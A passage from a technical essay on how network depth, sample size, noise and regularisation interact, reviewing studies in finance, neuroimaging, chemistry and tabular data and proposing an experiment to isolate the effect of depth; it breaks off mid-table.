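The three-layer network had 30,145 parameters, more than this estimate of the number of independent observations, and still had the highest R² of any single method. An unpenalised regression with as many coefficients would have been useless. The penalty, early stopping and averaging evidently kept the network's variance far below what its size suggests, at all five depths. On these data, this mattered far more than the number of layers.

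The same caution applies to other grouped data. Measurements of 300 patients from three hospitals may contain far fewer than 300 independent observations if diagnostic practices differ between the hospitals.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Finance researchers disagree about how well a large model can work with almost no data. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) forecast the monthly return of the whole US stock market from 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. They turned these into as many as 12,000 features by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of the variables, then fitted a linear regression on the features using only the previous 12 months of data. Trading on the forecasts made good profits in historical data, and performance improved as they added features. They called this improvement the "virtue of complexity".

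The random features act like a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, so adding more makes the network wider but not deeper. The finding is a version of double descent in finance. Nobody in the dispute has varied the number of layers.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months. With so many features it acts as a kernel method, so its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns, and the weights depend on how similar each month's variables are to the current ones. The similarity of two months is close to

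exp(−2 × squared distance between their variables)

Two months that are 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.14. Variables like the dividend ratio change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar to the current one. The forecast is therefore mostly an average of recent returns, with the latest weighted most heavily. Investors call a strategy that follows recent returns "momentum". When the variables fluctuate more, all past months look less similar, the weights shrink, and the strategy takes smaller positions.

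Nagel tested this in three ways:

- A simple rule with declining weights on the past 12 returns, scaled down when the variables were volatile, accounted for most of the strategy's abnormal profit.
- Adding artificial reversals to the returns, so that gains tended to be followed by losses, did not change the model's behaviour. It still bet on momentum and now lost money.
- Replacing the variables with versions that had lost most of their predictive content, but still changed as slowly as the originals, left the profits nearly the same.

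The second result is the most damaging, because a model that learned from its data should have detected the reversals or at least stopped trading against them. Nagel concludes that the historical profits came from a momentum rule that happened to do well in those years.

Another critic, Berk (2023), pointed out that the reported performance is an average over 1,000 sets of random features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic (2025) found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answered that averaging many small models in effect builds a large one. Fallahgoul (2025) derived bounds under which 12 months of data are too few to learn complicated relationships.

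In a longer reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) argue that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish nominal complexity, such as the number of features, from effective complexity, which is roughly how much freedom the fitted model has. They also stress that scarce data limit learning, which is the subject of the bound by Chen, Kelly and Malamud.

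A model with 12,000 features and 12 observations has a huge nominal complexity, but each of its forecasts is still a combination of 12 numbers. That makes the model safer than its size suggests, as Kelly and Malamud say. With only 12 observations, it also has very little to learn from, as Nagel says. By the break-even rule, even a single predictor that explains 1% of the variance needs about 101 independent months of data. Nagel accepts that the method could work with long records, because it could then search decades of data for months like the present.

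In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) continued the argument on a related task, combining many candidate portfolios of stocks into one that earns the most for its risk. They compared two ways of choosing among the many combinations that fit the past exactly. One minimizes the sum of squared weights, which spreads the weight over all candidates. The other minimizes the sum of absolute weights, which uses no more candidates than there are past observations.

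The spread-out and selective versions both improved as the number of candidates grew. The spread-out version then levelled off, while the selective version kept improving and overtook it, but only at very large numbers of candidates. The gain from adding candidates therefore depended on the rule for choosing among them. If the same holds for layers, the best depth for a noisy dataset would depend on how the analyst trains and penalises the network.

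## How much data extra layers need

If an extra layer lowers a network's bias and raises its variance, it should start to pay off once the dataset is large enough. Bias does not depend on the number of examples, n, while in simple cases variance is proportional to 1/n. Suppose the deeper of two networks has a squared bias that is lower by B and a variance that is higher by V/n. They predict equally well when

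n = V/B

and the deeper one is better beyond that point. With B = 0.05 and V = 10, the crossover comes at 200 examples. V grows with the noise variance, so four times as much noise would move the crossover to 800. It would also move to 800 if the layer removed only a quarter as much bias.

Medicine, biology and chemistry are good fields for finding the sample size at which deeper networks start to beat shallow ones, because their datasets range from dozens to many thousands of samples and researchers have compared many models on them. However, most of these studies compare a neural network with a non-neural method rather than networks of different depths.

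### Stroke patients

Bourached, Bonkhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms*, found an unusually clear crossover between a linear model and a network with seven hidden layers. They used both to predict stroke severity from the location of the brain damage in scans of 1,430 patients, with each scan compressed into 504 numbers. Both models had a penalty on large weights, and their settings were chosen from the same 49 combinations. The table gives R² on 286 test patients, averaged over 500 random splits of the data.

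| Training patients | Linear model | Seven hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 300 | 0.292 | 0.296 |
| 900 | 0.316 | 0.337 |

The linear model was significantly better with 100 patients and the network with 900. At 300 they tied.

The simple rule describes these results fairly well. With V and B chosen to match the first and last rows, it puts the crossover at about 206 patients and predicts that the network leads by 0.0085 at 300 patients, where the observed lead was 0.004. It also implies that the lead would never exceed about 0.027, however many patients the researchers added. Three data points are weak evidence, but this low limit suggests that most of the explainable variation was linear.

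Bourached and colleagues tested no model between the linear one, which has 505 parameters, and the network, which has about 434,000, so their experiment cannot show which layers produced the gain. One hidden layer might have done as well as seven.

The runs in the first row trained on 100 patients, but each used another 229 to choose the settings and the best point in training, and the 504 numbers came from an analysis of all 1,430 scans. Someone with 100 patients in total would have neither advantage. Bourached and colleagues also cite an earlier study of language problems after a stroke, with at most 132 patients, in which deep learning showed no advantage over linear methods.

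### Brain scans with no crossover

A much larger sample does not guarantee that a deep network will outperform a simpler model. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) used brain scans from UK Biobank, a British research project that collects health data from volunteers, in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*. They divided people into ten groups by age and sex and trained models to predict each person's group. The task therefore had ten classes, like the standard tests they ran for comparison, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

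The experiments compared linear models, kernel methods and neural networks trained on between 100 and 8,000 examples. Even the worst kernel method overtook the best linear model at around 1,000 images on the digits and around 4,000 on the clothing pictures. The table shows accuracy at the largest sample size.

| Data | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 89.8% | 98.6% |
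| Clothing | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| Brain, horizontal slice | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Brain, front-facing slice | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| Brain, side-facing slice | 37.4% | 36.2% |

On the brain scans, linear models, kernel methods and networks performed almost equally well at every sample size. The same was true for predicting fluid intelligence, household income and the number of people in the household. All the models, including the linear ones, were still improving at 8,000 people.

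Schulz and colleagues suspected that noise was the cause and tested this on the digits. They reduced each picture to eight numbers and added random noise to them. As they added more noise, the gap between kernel and linear methods narrowed and then vanished, and the accuracy curves no longer levelled off, much like those for the brain scans.

This result has two possible explanations. Noise may hide a nonlinear pattern that a larger sample would reveal, which corresponds to a larger V in the crossover rule. Or noise in the inputs may change the best predictor itself. Schulz and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with two classes of points scattered around five centres. The best boundary between the classes is U-shaped when the scatter is small and straight when it is large. When the boundary is straight, B is close to zero, and extra layers would add almost nothing at any sample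 size. Schulz and colleagues could not tell which explanation applies to brain scans.

Schulz and colleagues report that Tong He and others found in 2020 that three neural network designs did no better than kernel regression at predicting age, fluid intelligence and other traits from patterns of brain activity. In *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, a convolutional network was best at predicting sex, the elastic net (a penalised linear regression) was best at predicting neuroticism, and the two did equally well on fluid intelligence. The researchers tried hundreds of ways to measure brain activity and could not fully tune the networks for each, so the networks might have done better with more tuning.

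### The contrary result

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, repeated the ten-group task with 12,314 people from the same project and got the opposite result. With 10,000 training scans, their networks identified the right group 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the best non-neural method. The lead was significant whenever the training set was larger than the test set of 1,157 people. With 100 training scans, there was no substantial difference.

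Abrol and colleagues trained their networks on data from the whole brain, about 2.1 million measurements per person. Most of the networks in the earlier study used a single slice or a few hundred summary numbers. Abrol and colleagues argue that such limited inputs kept those networks from using their main strength, learning their own features. When they gave the non-neural methods the features that a network had learned, those methods predicted as well as the network.

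They also found a mistake in Schulz and colleagues' one experiment on whole brains, in which the network and a linear model had tied with an R² of 0.61 for age. R² is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the spread of the true ages. The network's code had swapped the true and predicted ages, so it divided by the spread of the predictions instead. Predictions vary less than true ages, so the swap made the ratio too large and the score too low. If the network's predictions were well calibrated, its correct R² would be about 0.72. The mistake did not affect the results for slices and summary numbers.

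Abrol and colleagues' own comparison has the opposite weakness. Their non-neural methods received only 784 numbers per scan, so the gap in accuracy reflects differences in both inputs and models. They compared depths only once. A network with five convolutional layers scored 58.19%, and one with six layers and more channels scored 58.22%.

### Brain age and the 2019 competition

Peng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, found no crossover either, but for a different reason. Their network was ahead of the elastic net from the start. On UK Biobank scans it predicted age better with as few as 50 people. It also did better at telling men's brains from women's:

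| Training scans | Elastic net | ResNet-50 | Seven-block network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,036 | 86.2% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

Three teams used scans from the same project. One found the network ahead from 50 people, another found it ahead from somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000, and the third found it still not ahead at 8,000. The elastic net in this table used measurements of brain regions rather than the images, and a better set of measurements might have closed much of the gap. In the 2020 study by Schulz and colleagues, a penalised logistic regression on 1,024 numbers computed from the whole image reached 98.0% on the same task with 8,000 scans.

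Both kinds of model also entered a 2019 competition to predict people's ages from brain scans, with about 2,640 scans for training and 660 for the final test. Peng and colleagues won by averaging the predictions of several networks, with a mean absolute error of 2.90 years. They used pretraining, so the win is not clear evidence for networks trained from scratch. *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning* (Da Costa, Dafflon and Pinaya, 2020) describes an entry that used support vector machines, tree ensembles and other non-neural methods. It finished in the top ten of 79 teams with an error of 3.76 years. The second-placed team was only 0.18 years behind the winner, so other strong entries came between the winner and the shallow entry.

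The same team's plain linear regression had an error of 13.6 years in cross-validation, about as bad as guessing the average age for everyone. Unlike the linear models that did well in the other brain studies, it had no penalty on its coefficients. Almost any network would have looked impressive compared with that regression.

Peng and colleagues also varied depth directly, which few biomedical studies do. They trained every network in the table on 12,949 scans with the same settings.

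| Network | Error on training scans (years) | Error on test scans (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-block network | 1.36 | 2.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 2.32 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.85 | 2.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.06 | 2.38 |

The small network had the lowest test error, but it differs from the others in more than depth. It has 3 million parameters, while ResNet-18 has 33 million and ResNet-50 has 46 million. The last three rows are a fairer test because those networks use the same kind of building block. Their test errors differ by at most 0.09 years, and each has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06. Tripling the depth from 50 to 152 layers therefore made no clear difference.

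In another experiment, with 2,072 scans, they added one fully connected layer of 64 units just before the output of the small network. The test error rose from 2.82 to 3.59 years, although the training error hardly changed (1.51 and 1.49). The layer added only about 4,000 parameters to the 3 million, so the increase in size probably doesn't explain the higher test error. But the enlarged network's validation error fluctuated about ten times as much as the small network's from one stage of training to the next. The stated uncertainty of the test error comes from resampling the test subjects, not retraining the network, so one unlucky training run could account for part of the gap.

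When scans are noisy, scanning each person for longer can help, as can adding more people. In *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* (2025), which did not use neural networks, predictions of age, sex and cognitive ability improved with both the number of people and the scanning time per person. For sex and cognition, when scans were short, adding people stopped helping after a point. Input noise should have this effect, since adding more short scans doesn't make each one as informative as a long scan.

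### Brain waves

Electrodes on the scalp can record brain waves, which people can use to control a computer by imagining movements. In 2017, Robin Schirrmeister and others tested a shallow convolutional network and a deep one with four blocks of convolution and pooling on such recordings. The deep network averaged 84.0% accuracy, about the same as the shallow one, and an established non-neural method averaged 82.1%.

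The shallow design's steps imitated those of the non-neural method, which measures the strength of brain waves in different frequency bands, so it differed from the deep design in more than its number of layers. The near-tie could mean that extra layers were unnecessary, or that built-in knowledge of the signal made up for their absence.

A broader 2024 benchmark by Sylvain Chevallier and others covered 30 methods on 36 public datasets. The best methods were non-neural and compared how the signals from different electrodes vary together. Deep networks needed a large amount of data to compete.

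### Molecules and proteins

Playe and Stoven (2020), in *Evaluation of deep and shallow learning methods in chemogenomics*, compared neural networks with non-neural methods for predicting which drugs act on which proteins. Their three datasets had 874 known interactions involving proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, 13,070 involving human proteins, and about 56,000 from the ChEMBL database.

The non-neural methods were clearly better on the smallest dataset, but the networks were better on the human dataset, especially for proteins or molecules that had not appeared in training. The table compares a matrix factorisation, which describes each drug and each protein by a short list of numbers, with a network that learns from the molecule's structure and the protein's sequence. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the pairs a model ranks at the top interact.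 Random ranking would score about 17%.

| Test pairs | Factorisation, 874 interactions | Network, 874 interactions | Factorisation, 56,000 interactions | Network, 56,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 59.9% | 49.1% | 78.0% | 76.9% |
| New protein | 35.6% | 28.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| New molecule | 60.1% | 46.1% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Both new | 34.5% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 35.6% |

Even with 56,000 interactions, the network performed best only when the molecule was new. The amount of data the network needed therefore depended on the kind of prediction, even within a single dataset. Drugs in the largest dataset had many more known targets each, which probably helped the factorisation on drugs that were already in its training data.

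Playe and Stoven conclude that networks are preferable from about 10,000 interactions and non-neural methods below a few thousand. But their datasets differ in species and source as well as size. To trace a learning curve, they would have had to train on random subsets of one dataset. The networks did poorly on the small dataset even though they were tuned extensively and the factorisation ran with its default settings. The labels were also noisy in one direction, since Playe and Stoven counted every untested pair as non-interacting. They tried one to four layers in the part of the network that makes the prediction and chose three for their reference network, but do not give a score for each depth.

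Koutsoukas, Monaghan and colleagues (2017, *Deep-learning*) compared how well models recognise molecules that act on a particular protein. Each of the seven datasets had between 506 and 1,911 active molecules and about ten times as many decoys, which the researchers assumed to be inactive. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On average, tuned networks scored 0.009 higher than a kernel support vector machine, 0.021 higher than a random forest and 0.052 higher than a linear support vector machine.

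The networks' lead over the kernel method is tiny, but it appeared on all seven datasets and is probably real. The stated significance is exaggerated because it counts three repeats on each dataset as independent comparisons. The smallest p-value for the networks' lead over another method, 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, equals 1/2²¹, the minimum for 21 independent comparisons. With only seven, one per dataset, the same test cannot give a p-value below 1/128, or about 0.008.

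Koutsoukas and colleagues also report that networks with two to four hidden layers scored 0.062 higher on average than a network with one. However, the single-layer network had 10 units, while the deeper ones had 500 to 3,500 per layer, and all but one of the deeper networks also used dropout. A fair comparison would have used a single-layer network with thousands of units and dropout.

The nonlinear methods coped well with up to 20% artificial noise in the data. Above 30%, naive Bayes did well, and at 50% it beat the more sophisticated methods on several datasets. Naive Bayes treats each feature of a molecule as separate evidence. Its success fits the textbook view that noise favours rigid models, but a comparison between types of model does not show whether noise favours two hidden layers over four.

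### Genes

Biologists want to predict how a cell responds when they switch genes on or off. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep models with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the deep models beat the baselines. Five of the models had been pretrained on large collections of cell data. For a pair of genes, one baseline just added up the changes observed when each gene was altered alone.

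One of the datasets covered tens of thousands of cells but only 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Thousands of cells with the same altered gene give a precise measurement of just one response, so a model that has to predict the response to a new pair has only a couple of hundred examples to learn from. Similarly, in the stock return data, thousands of stocks in one month amounted to far fewer independent observations.

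### Thousands of structures on small image sets

D'souza, Huang and Yeh (2020), in *Structural Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the network itself. They listed every convolutional network they could build from a few types of layer under a cap on VC dimension, which came to 7,103 structures for the digits. They trained all of them on 100, 500 and 1,000 digits, then repeated the process with other structures for 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 3,300 microscope images of dividing and non-dividing cells. Finally, they adjusted the width of the five best structures for each dataset.

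The table describes the winners. The depth counts hidden layers with weights.

| Data | Examples | Hidden layers in the best network | Accuracy on validation images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 8 | 100% | 68.3% |
| Digits | 500 | 7 | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| Digits | 1,000 | 7 | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | 5,000 | 3 | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| Cells | 3,300 | 7 | 95.9% | 94.1% |

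The best network for 100 digits was deeper than the best one for 5,000 photographs. D'souza and colleagues conclude that the best structure depends more on the type of data than on the sample size. Plots of error against depth had nearly the same shape for all three samples of digits, and larger samples favored more layers only slightly. That agrees with Bornschein and colleagues, who found no clear reversals in how large networks ranked on small and large samples.

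Across all the structures, error on the digits and photographs fell with depth at first and then rose sharply. The cell images showed no clear trend. D'souza and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the rise, but they plot only validation error. Their networks had no shortcut connections and shared one learning rate, so some of the deepest may have failed to train. The capped quantity also grows with both parameters and layers, so the deepest networks had to have few parameters.

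For the smallest digit sample, in the first row, D'souza and colleagues had only 40 validation images to choose between thousands of networks. The network they chose had a perfect score on those images but scored 68.3% on the full test set. With so few validation images, the reported best depth is close to a guess.

### Why no single number follows

| Study | Comparison | Where the more flexible model moved ahead |
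|---|---|---|
| Bourached and colleagues | Linear model and seven hidden layers | Between 200 and 900 patients |
| Schulz and colleagues, digits | Linear and kernel methods | About 1,000 images |
| Schulz and colleagues, clothing | Linear and kernel methods | About 4,000 images |
| Schulz and colleagues, brain slices | Linear models and networks | Not by 8,000 people |
| Abrol and colleagues | Non-neural methods and networks | Between 1,000 and 2,000 people |
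| Peng and colleagues | Elastic net and network | Already ahead at 50 people |
| Playe and Stoven | Non-neural methods and networks | Between 874 and 13,070 interactions |

The crossovers range from below 50 examples to above 8,000, partly because teams fed their models different inputs. When a network given the raw image is compared with a method given someone's summary of it, the crossover depends on how good the summary is. A better summary can move the crossover by thousands of examples without any change to the network.

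In the crossover rule, V depends on the noise, the number of inputs and how tightly training constrains the network. B depends on how much structure the simpler model misses. In the health-risk study by Smith and colleagues, a hidden layer of two units captured everything the larger networks did. B was therefore zero for any further layer, and no amount of data would have produced a crossover.

These studies don't support a rule such as "use a deep network above 1,000 examples", because none of the entries in the table compares a network with two hidden layers to the same network with five.

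### How small test sets blur the results

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if the test set is too small. A model that is right 80% of the time, tested on 200 cases, has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. Its score could easily fall anywhere between 74.5% and 85.5%.

Testing two models on the same cases makes the comparison less noisy, because hard cases are hard for both. If exactly one of the two is right on 20 of the 200 cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If one model is right on 12 of those 20 cases and the other on 8, the gap is two points, which could be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap at this rate of disagreement requires about 2,000 test cases. A dataset of 300 rows is therefore too small to show reliably whether a third layer improves the score by two points.

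Small test sets also distort published results, because their scores vary widely and those that are high by chance are more likely to be published. Schulz and colleagues cite a review of brain-scan studies in which, for most disorders, reported accuracy fell as the sample grew. More data should not make a model worse, so the scores from small samples were probably too high. Bourached and colleagues mention similar over-optimism in studies of up to 150 people.

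Repeating the random split 500 times, as they did, averages out chance differences between splits, but every split reuses the same 1,430 patients. The narrow margins of error, about 0.006 either way, therefore show that the averages are stable for those patients. Judging from the margins, R² had a standard deviation of nearly 0.07 across single splits, more than three times the network's lead at 900 patients.

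### Copies in the test set

Some comparisons go wrong before any model is trained. In *BreastNet18*, Montaha, Azam and colleagues (2021) classified breast tumours from 1,442 mammograms. To get more training data, they made seven altered copies of each image, bringing the total to 11,536. By their description, they then split this enlarged set into training, validation and test images.

If 70% of the images went into training, more than 99.9% of the test images would have had at least one other version of the same mammogram in the training set. A network could then score well by recognising a patient's image instead of identifying the tumour type. The best network scored 98.0% on the test images, while others, including ResNet-50, scored below 80%. Part of that difference may reflect how well each network memorises images. Montaha and colleagues cite a test in which six networks did well on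 validation images but had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on new collections of mammograms.

Dividing the patients into training and test sets, and then copying only the training images, prevents this error. A deeper network with more capacity to memorise gains most from leaked copies, so the error could make extra layers look useful when they are not.

### A design that would isolate depth

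To test depth, researchers would start with one dataset of at least 20,000 rows and set aside 10,000 as a permanent test set. They would then draw random training samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 rows from the rest. Any rows used to choose settings would have to come out of those samples, so that a sample of 100 provides only 100 labelled cases for both training and choosing settings.

On each sample, they would train networks of the same design with one to six hidden layers. To separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count, they would run the experiment twice, once with a constant width and once with narrower layers in the deeper networks, so that the number of parameters stays roughly constant. With 50 inputs, one output and a budget of 5,000 parameters, the widths in the second version would be as follows.

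| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4,993 |
| 3 | 38 | 4,941 |
| 6 | 26 | 4,863 |

If extra layers hurt in the first version but not in the second, the cause is the network's size. If they hurt in both, the cause is more likely depth, although narrow layers can also be a bottleneck, as the two-unit fifth layer probably was in the stock-return study. A third run at several times the budget would help show whether narrow layers are the problem.

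The researchers would give every depth the same number of tuning trials and report both training and test error, to distinguish overfitting from failed training. They would run the experiment with and without shortcut connections, since these connections moved the best depth from 3 layers to 21 in one earlier test. They would add known amounts of random noise to the training outcomes and keep the test outcomes clean. The experiment could then test the crossover rule's prediction that doubling the noise variance roughly doubles the number of examples at which a given layer starts to help.

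Six depths, four sample sizes, three noise levels, two ways to set the width and two ways to connect the layers make 288 combinations. Using 20 random samples per combination and 50 tuning trials per sample would require 288,000 short training runs. Networks of 5,000 parameters train in seconds on samples this small, so the runs would take days or weeks on a single machine.

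## Whether regularisation removes the cost of depth

By the crossover rule, an extra layer starts to help at V/B examples, where V reflects the variance it adds and B is the squared bias it removes. Regularisation lowers V. If it could bring V down to zero, an unnecessary layer would do no harm. In practice, analysts with small datasets have to choose how much regularisation to use from the same few examples they train on.

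### Shrinking one coefficient

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is b, and training gives an estimate that is right on average but has variance v. Multiplying the estimate by a factor s between 0 and 1 pulls it towards zero. This adds a bias of (1 − s)b and cuts the variance to s²v, so

expected squared error = (1 − s)²b² + s²v

The error is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − s)b² + 2sv, is zero. Solving for s gives

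s = b²/(b² + v)

With b = v = 1, the best factor is 0.5, and the error falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| True value b | Variance v | Best factor | Error without shrinking | Error at the best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the best factor, the error is never higher than either v, the error of leaving the estimate alone, or b², the error of dropping the coefficient. A coefficient that the model doesn't need adds no error, because its best factor is zero. If this carried over to networks, the right amount of regularisation would keep any extra layer from increasing the error.

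The analyst can't apply the formula exactly because it contains b, the number they are trying to estimate. Suppose a regression has 100 useless inputs, unrelated to each other and each with a variance of 1, and each estimated coefficient has a variance of 0.01. Together, the useless inputs add 1 to the expected squared error. If the analyst halves every coefficient because that suits the useful ones, the useless ones still add 0.25. Using a single regularisation strength for all the weights therefore reduces the error from unnecessary parameters but does not remove it.

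### How the methods limit variance

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. For a single coefficient with an unpenalised estimate b̂, minimising (w − b̂)² + λw² gives w = b̂/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 halves the estimate. In a network, the effect compounds with depth. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has two sets of weights, so if it has no bias terms, shrinking every weight by 10% shrinks the output to 0.9² = 81% of its former size. With ten hidden layers, the output shrinks to 0.9¹¹ = 31%. A penalty that suits one depth may therefore be wrong for another, and an experiment that uses the same λ at every depth does not compare them fairly.

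Early stopping ends training before the network fully fits the data. If training starts at zero and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to b̂, the coefficient reaches 52% of b̂ after seven steps and 98.5% after 40. Stopping at seven steps has almost the same effect as weight decay with λ = 1. The analyst normally decides when to stop by watching the error on held-out examples.

When dropout switches off units with probability p, it scales up the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p). Zhao (2021), in *Regularization Effect of Dropout*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, works through the case of linear regression. On average, dropping inputs adds a penalty to the loss equal to

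p/(1 − p) × the average over the examples of Σⱼ(wⱼxⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the weight on input xⱼ. If the inputs are unrelated and equally scaled, this is weight decay with λ = p/(1 − p), and every coefficient shrinks by the factor 1 − p. Dropping inputs half the time therefore halves the coefficients. Zhao confirmed on California house prices that the penalty and dropout give almost identical results once there are enough data. In a network with nonlinear units, the penalty has too many terms to write down. It also depends on the training examples, so a large network with few examples can find weights that make the penalty small while still fitting the noise.

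Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each example, such as mirrored or shifted photographs, with the label unchanged. This discourages the network from treating a photograph and its mirror image differently. It works only if the alteration doesn't change the correct label, which is easy to judge for a photograph of a dog but not for a row of blood test results. It also does not remove label noise, because every copy of a mislabelled example has the same wrong label.

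If each network's prediction in an ensemble has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the average of M predictions has variance

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five networks reduces the variance to 0.6v, and averaging 20 reduces it to 0.525v. When the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the training sample. Averaging more networks does not remove that share, and noisier outcomes increase it.

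Sharing weights across layers directly limits the number of parameters. If the second to tenth layers in the network of Olson and colleagues all used the same weights, its parameter count for 15 inputs would fall from 92,601 to 11,801, though it would still process its inputs in ten steps.

### Nine layers on 40 tables

Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, tested how much a plain deep network gains from regularisation. They used the same network, with nine layers of 512 units and about two million parameters, for all 40 datasets. For each dataset, they searched for the best combination of 13 techniques, including weight decay, dropout, several kinds of augmentation and shortcut connections. The search covered 19 settings and tried up to 760 combinations. They trained on 60% of the rows, compared combinations on another 20%, retrained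 with the best one on both parts and tested on the last 20%.

The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. The tuned combination beat the same network without regularisation on 35 of the 40 datasets. It beat the network with tuned dropout alone on 30 datasets and lost on 8. It beat XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on 26 and lost on 12. The table shows the seven datasets with fewer than 1,100 rows.

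| Dataset | Rows | No regularisation | Dropout only | Best combination | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arrhythmia | 452 | 38.0% | 38.7% | 61.5% | 48.8% |
| Australian credit | 690 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 89.7% |
| Blood donation | 748 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Vehicle shapes | 846 | 83.8% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Annealing | 898 | 84.1% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 69.4% | 68.1% | 74.6% | 68.9% |
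| Business descriptions | 1,080 | 87.5% | 90.7% | 95.8% | 94.9% |

Tuned regularisation usually helped on small tables too, and it helped more than dropout alone. But Kadra and colleagues split each dataset only once, and these test sets have between 90 and 216 rows. On the vehicle data, the gap between the first and third scores is about two test cases. The large gain on the arrhythmia data is also imprecise, because it comes from 90 test cases spread over many classes.

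The comparison was fair to the unregularised network, since Kadra and colleagues had first chosen the learning rate and other fixed settings to suit it. They did not vary the depth, so a regularised network with two layers might have done as well as their network with nine. They suggest tuning the network's design and the regularisers together in future work.

Some of the gain may not come from lower variance, because shortcut connections also make deep networks easier to train. On a dataset of 284,807 card payments, the best combination of regularisers scored 92.5%, while the plain network scored 50%, the score for giving every case the same answer. Overfitting is unlikely to explain that score with so many rows, so the plain network's training had probably failed. It matters little to an analyst which problem the regularisers solved, but an experiment that mixes overfitting with failed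 training can't show how much variance the extra layers added.

### Dropout with few examples

Researchers disagree about whether dropout still works when data are scarce. In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, Brigato and Iocchi (2020) trained networks with four convolutional layers on 100 to 12,800 images from each of three collections and found that dropout generally helped. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the accuracy of a medium-sized network from 53.4% to 64.1% with 400 images. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of their largest four-layer network by 1.8 percentage points with 100 images and by 3 to 4 points with 400 or more. On pictures of clothing, it made little difference.

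Zhao found that dropout helped only in a middle range of sample sizes. With very few examples, it did not help and sometimes made predictions worse. The 2014 paper by Nitish Srivastava and others that introduced dropout as a standard method had reported higher error with dropout on the smallest samples, and Zhao reproduced that result.

| | Brigato and Iocchi | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real images, mostly labelled correctly | Simulated, mostly with ten inputs |
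| Network | Four convolutional layers | Two fully connected hidden layers |
| Where units were dropped | Last layer only | Inputs and both hidden layers |
| Share dropped | 40% or 70% | 50% |
| Effect on the smallest samples | Usually a small gain | No gain, sometimes harm |

One of Zhao's simulations resembles the data at issue here. Only one of its ten inputs carries any information about the class, and the best possible classifier is right about 69% of the time. To see whether a trained network relied on the nine noise inputs, Zhao removed the informative one and checked how well the rest of the network still fitted the training labels. Dropout reduced the reliance on noise when samples were large but increased it when they were small.

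Much of the conflict probably comes from where each study dropped units. In Zhao's simulation, dropout removed the only informative input in half of the training steps, so the network had to fit the labels from columns of noise. With only a few dozen rows, some of those columns match the labels by chance. Brigato and Iocchi dropped units only in the last layer, after the network had combined information from the whole image. Dropping inputs is therefore risky when only a few of many columns are useful.

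Zhao also found that larger networks needed more data before dropout worked. Dropout began to help at about 100 examples with 10 units per layer, but it took at least 1,000 examples with 1,000 units per layer. The thesis varied width but not depth. If extra layers have the same effect, dropout would fail for deep networks on small datasets, where they need it most. Dropout did little for the ten-layer network of Olson and colleagues.

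### How augmentation moves the crossover

Brigato and Iocchi also compared their four-layer network with a 20-layer residual network, with and without augmentation. This comparison comes closer to testing whether regularisation makes up for depth. The table gives both networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. The four-layer network used 70% dropout throughout, and the 20-layer network used none.

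| Training images | 4 layers | 20 layers | 4 layers, augmented | 20 layers, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
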